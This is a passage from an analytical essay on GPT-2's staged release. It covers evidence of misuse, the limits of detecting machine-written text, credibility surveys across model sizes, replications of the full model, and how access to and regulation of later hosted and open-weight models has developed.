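The next six months provide better evidence because the site stayed popular and moved to a larger model. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing it. It concluded that less skilled groups, which were most likely to need a website, were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

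That is fairly good evidence against large public campaigns and weak evidence against anything small or secret. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance of a large campaign and, separately, a 50% chance that a few trolls are pasting GPT-2's text into comment sections. Suppose also that OpenAI's monitoring would catch the campaign 80% of the time and the trolls 10% of the time. If OpenAI finds nothing, the probability of a campaign should fall to 17%, but that of the trolls only to 47%. A troll using King's site had no need to discuss it on a forum first. State-backed groups had good reason to keep quiet, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

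Scanning the web for machine-written text wouldn't have settled the matter either. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, in tests where half the samples were real and half were fake. Detection is much harder on real websites. If 1,000 of a million comments are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time will flag 950 of them, along with 49,950 comments by people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged comments will be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, half the flagged comments in this example would be machine-written. Short comments are also harder to classify, and OpenAI's detector passed 90% accuracy only at around 70 words.

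Even a perfect detector couldn't have isolated the effect of King's site, because anyone running the same model at home could produce the same kind of text. Telling the two apart would have required matching posts elsewhere against the site's logs, which King doesn't appear to have published. Comparing online abuse before and after the launch wouldn't have worked well either, because OpenAI published the 355M weights and GROVER's public demonstration went online that same month.

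The Middlebury Institute's study examined what people could do with GPT-2, whether or not anyone was doing it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They generated about 50 texts with each version and compared their vocabulary and topics with those of the sources. The texts quickly took on their sources' vocabulary, and a clustering program could largely sort them by ideology. The texts sometimes strayed from that ideology, as when the white supremacist version called for the destruction of Christianity before going back to attacking Islam.

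Similar vocabulary doesn't make a text persuasive, and the researchers had not yet tested these texts on readers. Still, when OpenAI announced the release of the full weights, it accepted that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 for propaganda. King's site offered no fine-tuning, so this risk came from OpenAI's releases.

The study also found that fine-tuning made GPT-2's output much harder for GROVER to detect. But GROVER almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so the researchers argued that it would be grounds for suspicion if GROVER flagged even 1% or 2% of the text from one group of accounts. That helps an investigator who is already examining a particular network, but it wouldn't help find one person who occasionally pastes in a generated paragraph.

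Nine months was also a short time to look for harm. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the staged release. Clark compared predictions about AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. OpenAI's failure to find misuse by November 2019 is therefore a poor test of its original prediction, but a better test of whether the staged release was preventing an immediate wave of abuse.

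### Model size

If the larger models were much more convincing than the 355M model, most of the danger came from models that OpenAI was still withholding when King's site opened. The best evidence on this comes from surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the technology group Politiwatch. They first tested samples that a person had selected, then samples that a program had produced and cleaned up, so the two sets of results bear on different questions.

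Each GPT-2 model wrote 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article from its first one or two paragraphs, and a person chose the three or four most readable. Solaiman and colleagues reported that readers judged the 355M model's samples credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article, and one sample from the 774M model scored higher than the real article. OpenAI separately gave figures in August of 72% for GPT-2's articles in one group of readers and 83% for real ones, again with a person choosing the samples.

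The second study left out the selection step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models from the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and scaled the total to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

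| Model | Selected samples: judged credible | Automated samples: mean score out of 10 | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | About 66% | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | About 75% | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | About 75% | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Both steps roughly doubled the number of parameters, so their gains can be compared directly, and the second was less than a third of the first. Neither gain was large. Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so the scaling presumably subtracted 2 from the total. The first gain would then be about 0.22 of a point per question, and the second about 0.06.

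The 0.19 difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the two larger models were equally good. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 0.19 would be about the size of the standard error with 200 people per group, and would need about 850 per group to be significant. Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant in a larger survey. The full model also received more perfect scores, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

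Someone using King's site could keep clicking and choose the best result, so the selected samples better show what a visitor could post. A spammer who had downloaded the weights and was generating thousands of messages couldn't read them all, so the automated scores are more relevant for spam. The 355M model did worse than its successors on both measures, but it was already good enough to convince many readers. In August, King moved the site to the 774M model, which scored nearly as well in the surveys as the largest GPT-2 model.

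The surveys don't show how well GPT-2 would do on other subjects, since all the automated stories began with the same sentence about foreign policy. The respondents were also more female, more Democratic and better educated than the US population. Kreps and McCain thought that better-educated readers might be quicker to spot errors, in which case the general public would give higher scores. Because they surveyed readers in order of model size, starting with the smallest, some of the difference between models could have come from the date or from who was online.

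Readers forgave many mistakes, including the kind of contradictions Marcus collected. One complained that a story from the 355M model had the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars", but another who rated a story from that model trusted a gut feeling. The models differed more in accuracy than in clarity or believability, but readers cared more about believability and often made excuses for errors. This helps explain why the scores were so close.

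Many respondents couldn't follow the logic of the stories, and some suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine might have written them. That possibility doesn't seem to have occurred to them, although Talk to Transformer had been online for months by the time Kreps and McCain published this result in October.

### Replication

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July. Leahy had trained it for about a week on hardware that Google provided for free, using code written to match OpenAI's paper. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy thanked Google's engineers but called their documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare".

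After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided not to publish the model. It also turned out to be a poor copy of GPT-2. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, Leahy reported its perplexity on three standard tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

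| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 gave the right word a typical probability of about 12%, and Leahy's copy gave it less than 1%. Leahy thought the copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, but held it back partly because its faults seemed easy to fix and someone could have saved computing time by starting from it instead of from scratch. Leahy also meant the decision as a gesture, having come to think that AI researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before anyone built something truly dangerous.

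By August, six months after deciding to withhold the full-size model, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had publicly released a full-size model.

That changed later the same month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the two as master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted GROVER's published code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and collected web pages through Reddit links as OpenAI had done. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

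The students put the cost at about $50,000, the estimated value of the cloud computing that Google had provided. This is very close to Howard's February estimate for a single training run. Slower training would have cost less. Replication was harder than the students' lack of experience suggests, because they had free hardware and working code from GROVER's developers. Those developers had at first withheld their own largest models, but their code made it easier to copy the model OpenAI was withholding.

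Gokaslan and colleagues gave two main reasons for publishing. They argued that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and they had shown that many others could replicate it. They also believed that large language models were the best defence against machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

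The first reason is stronger. The replication showed that the delay couldn't last long, although that didn't mean the Brown team had to end it. The second reason became weaker in November, when Solaiman and colleagues reported that RoBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text, made a more accurate detector than a GPT-2 model of similar capacity. Researchers could also train detectors on the samples that OpenAI had published in May, without the full model. But Cohen was right about tests that samples couldn't support, such as how well a detector works after someone fine-tunes the generator.

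The Brown release weakened OpenAI's control in a way that King's site never did, because any programmer could download an equivalent of the full model and fine-tune it more than two months before OpenAI's own release. The students also provided a notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs code through a web browser. It was harder to use than King's page, but it removed most of the installation work. King could presumably have run the students' model on Talk to Transformer in August, but reporters didn't describe the site as running the full-sized model until November, after OpenAI had published it.

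Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release hadn't been particularly useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. People were still downloading the students' dataset close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

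Replication became much cheaper too. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's software could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on one rented server. That model has about a twelfth of the full version's parameters, so the $20 price isn't directly comparable with the $50,000 cost in 2019.

### Access to later models

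OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through a programming interface, without its weights. At first, developers could only send prompts and receive text. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed more open, and the full GPT-2 was well below that size.

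A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI tried a staged release of Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which may undo some of the developer's safety work.

As long as only the developer has the weights, a government can also have a model shut down. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to halt foreign use of its models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that the country needed a more stable regulatory system. Such an order would have done little about copies on users' own computers. In *How Export Controls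 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

The rules for American hosted models remain unclear. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, the government's framework for the most advanced models is "voluntary" in name only, and officials reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points still unknown, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

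Research on model releases has also moved closer to the question of practical access, which King's site raised. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman and colleagues, separates this access from release itself and divides it into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the model), technical usability (whether they know how), and utility (whether it does what they need, for example in their own language). Talk to Transformer improved the first two for GPT-2 because King supplied the computers and a simple web page, but the model still wrote poor Spanish.

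The resources needed to run a model limit access to recent large models much more than they did to GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even in a compressed form. A hosted version cost $16 per million tokens of output. At that price, generating 12.5 billion tokens would cost as much as buying the processors, not counting electricity or the rest of the server. Most people can use a model of this size only if somebody else hosts it.

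Solaiman and colleagues also give examples of harm that easy interfaces have made possible. People have used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code, and have used apps built on image generators to make sexual images of others, including minors, without their consent. These are stronger grounds for worrying about usability than anything OpenAI found in 2019. An operator that hosts a model can intervene, but Solaiman and colleagues warn that intervening becomes expensive with heavy traffic and doesn't always work.
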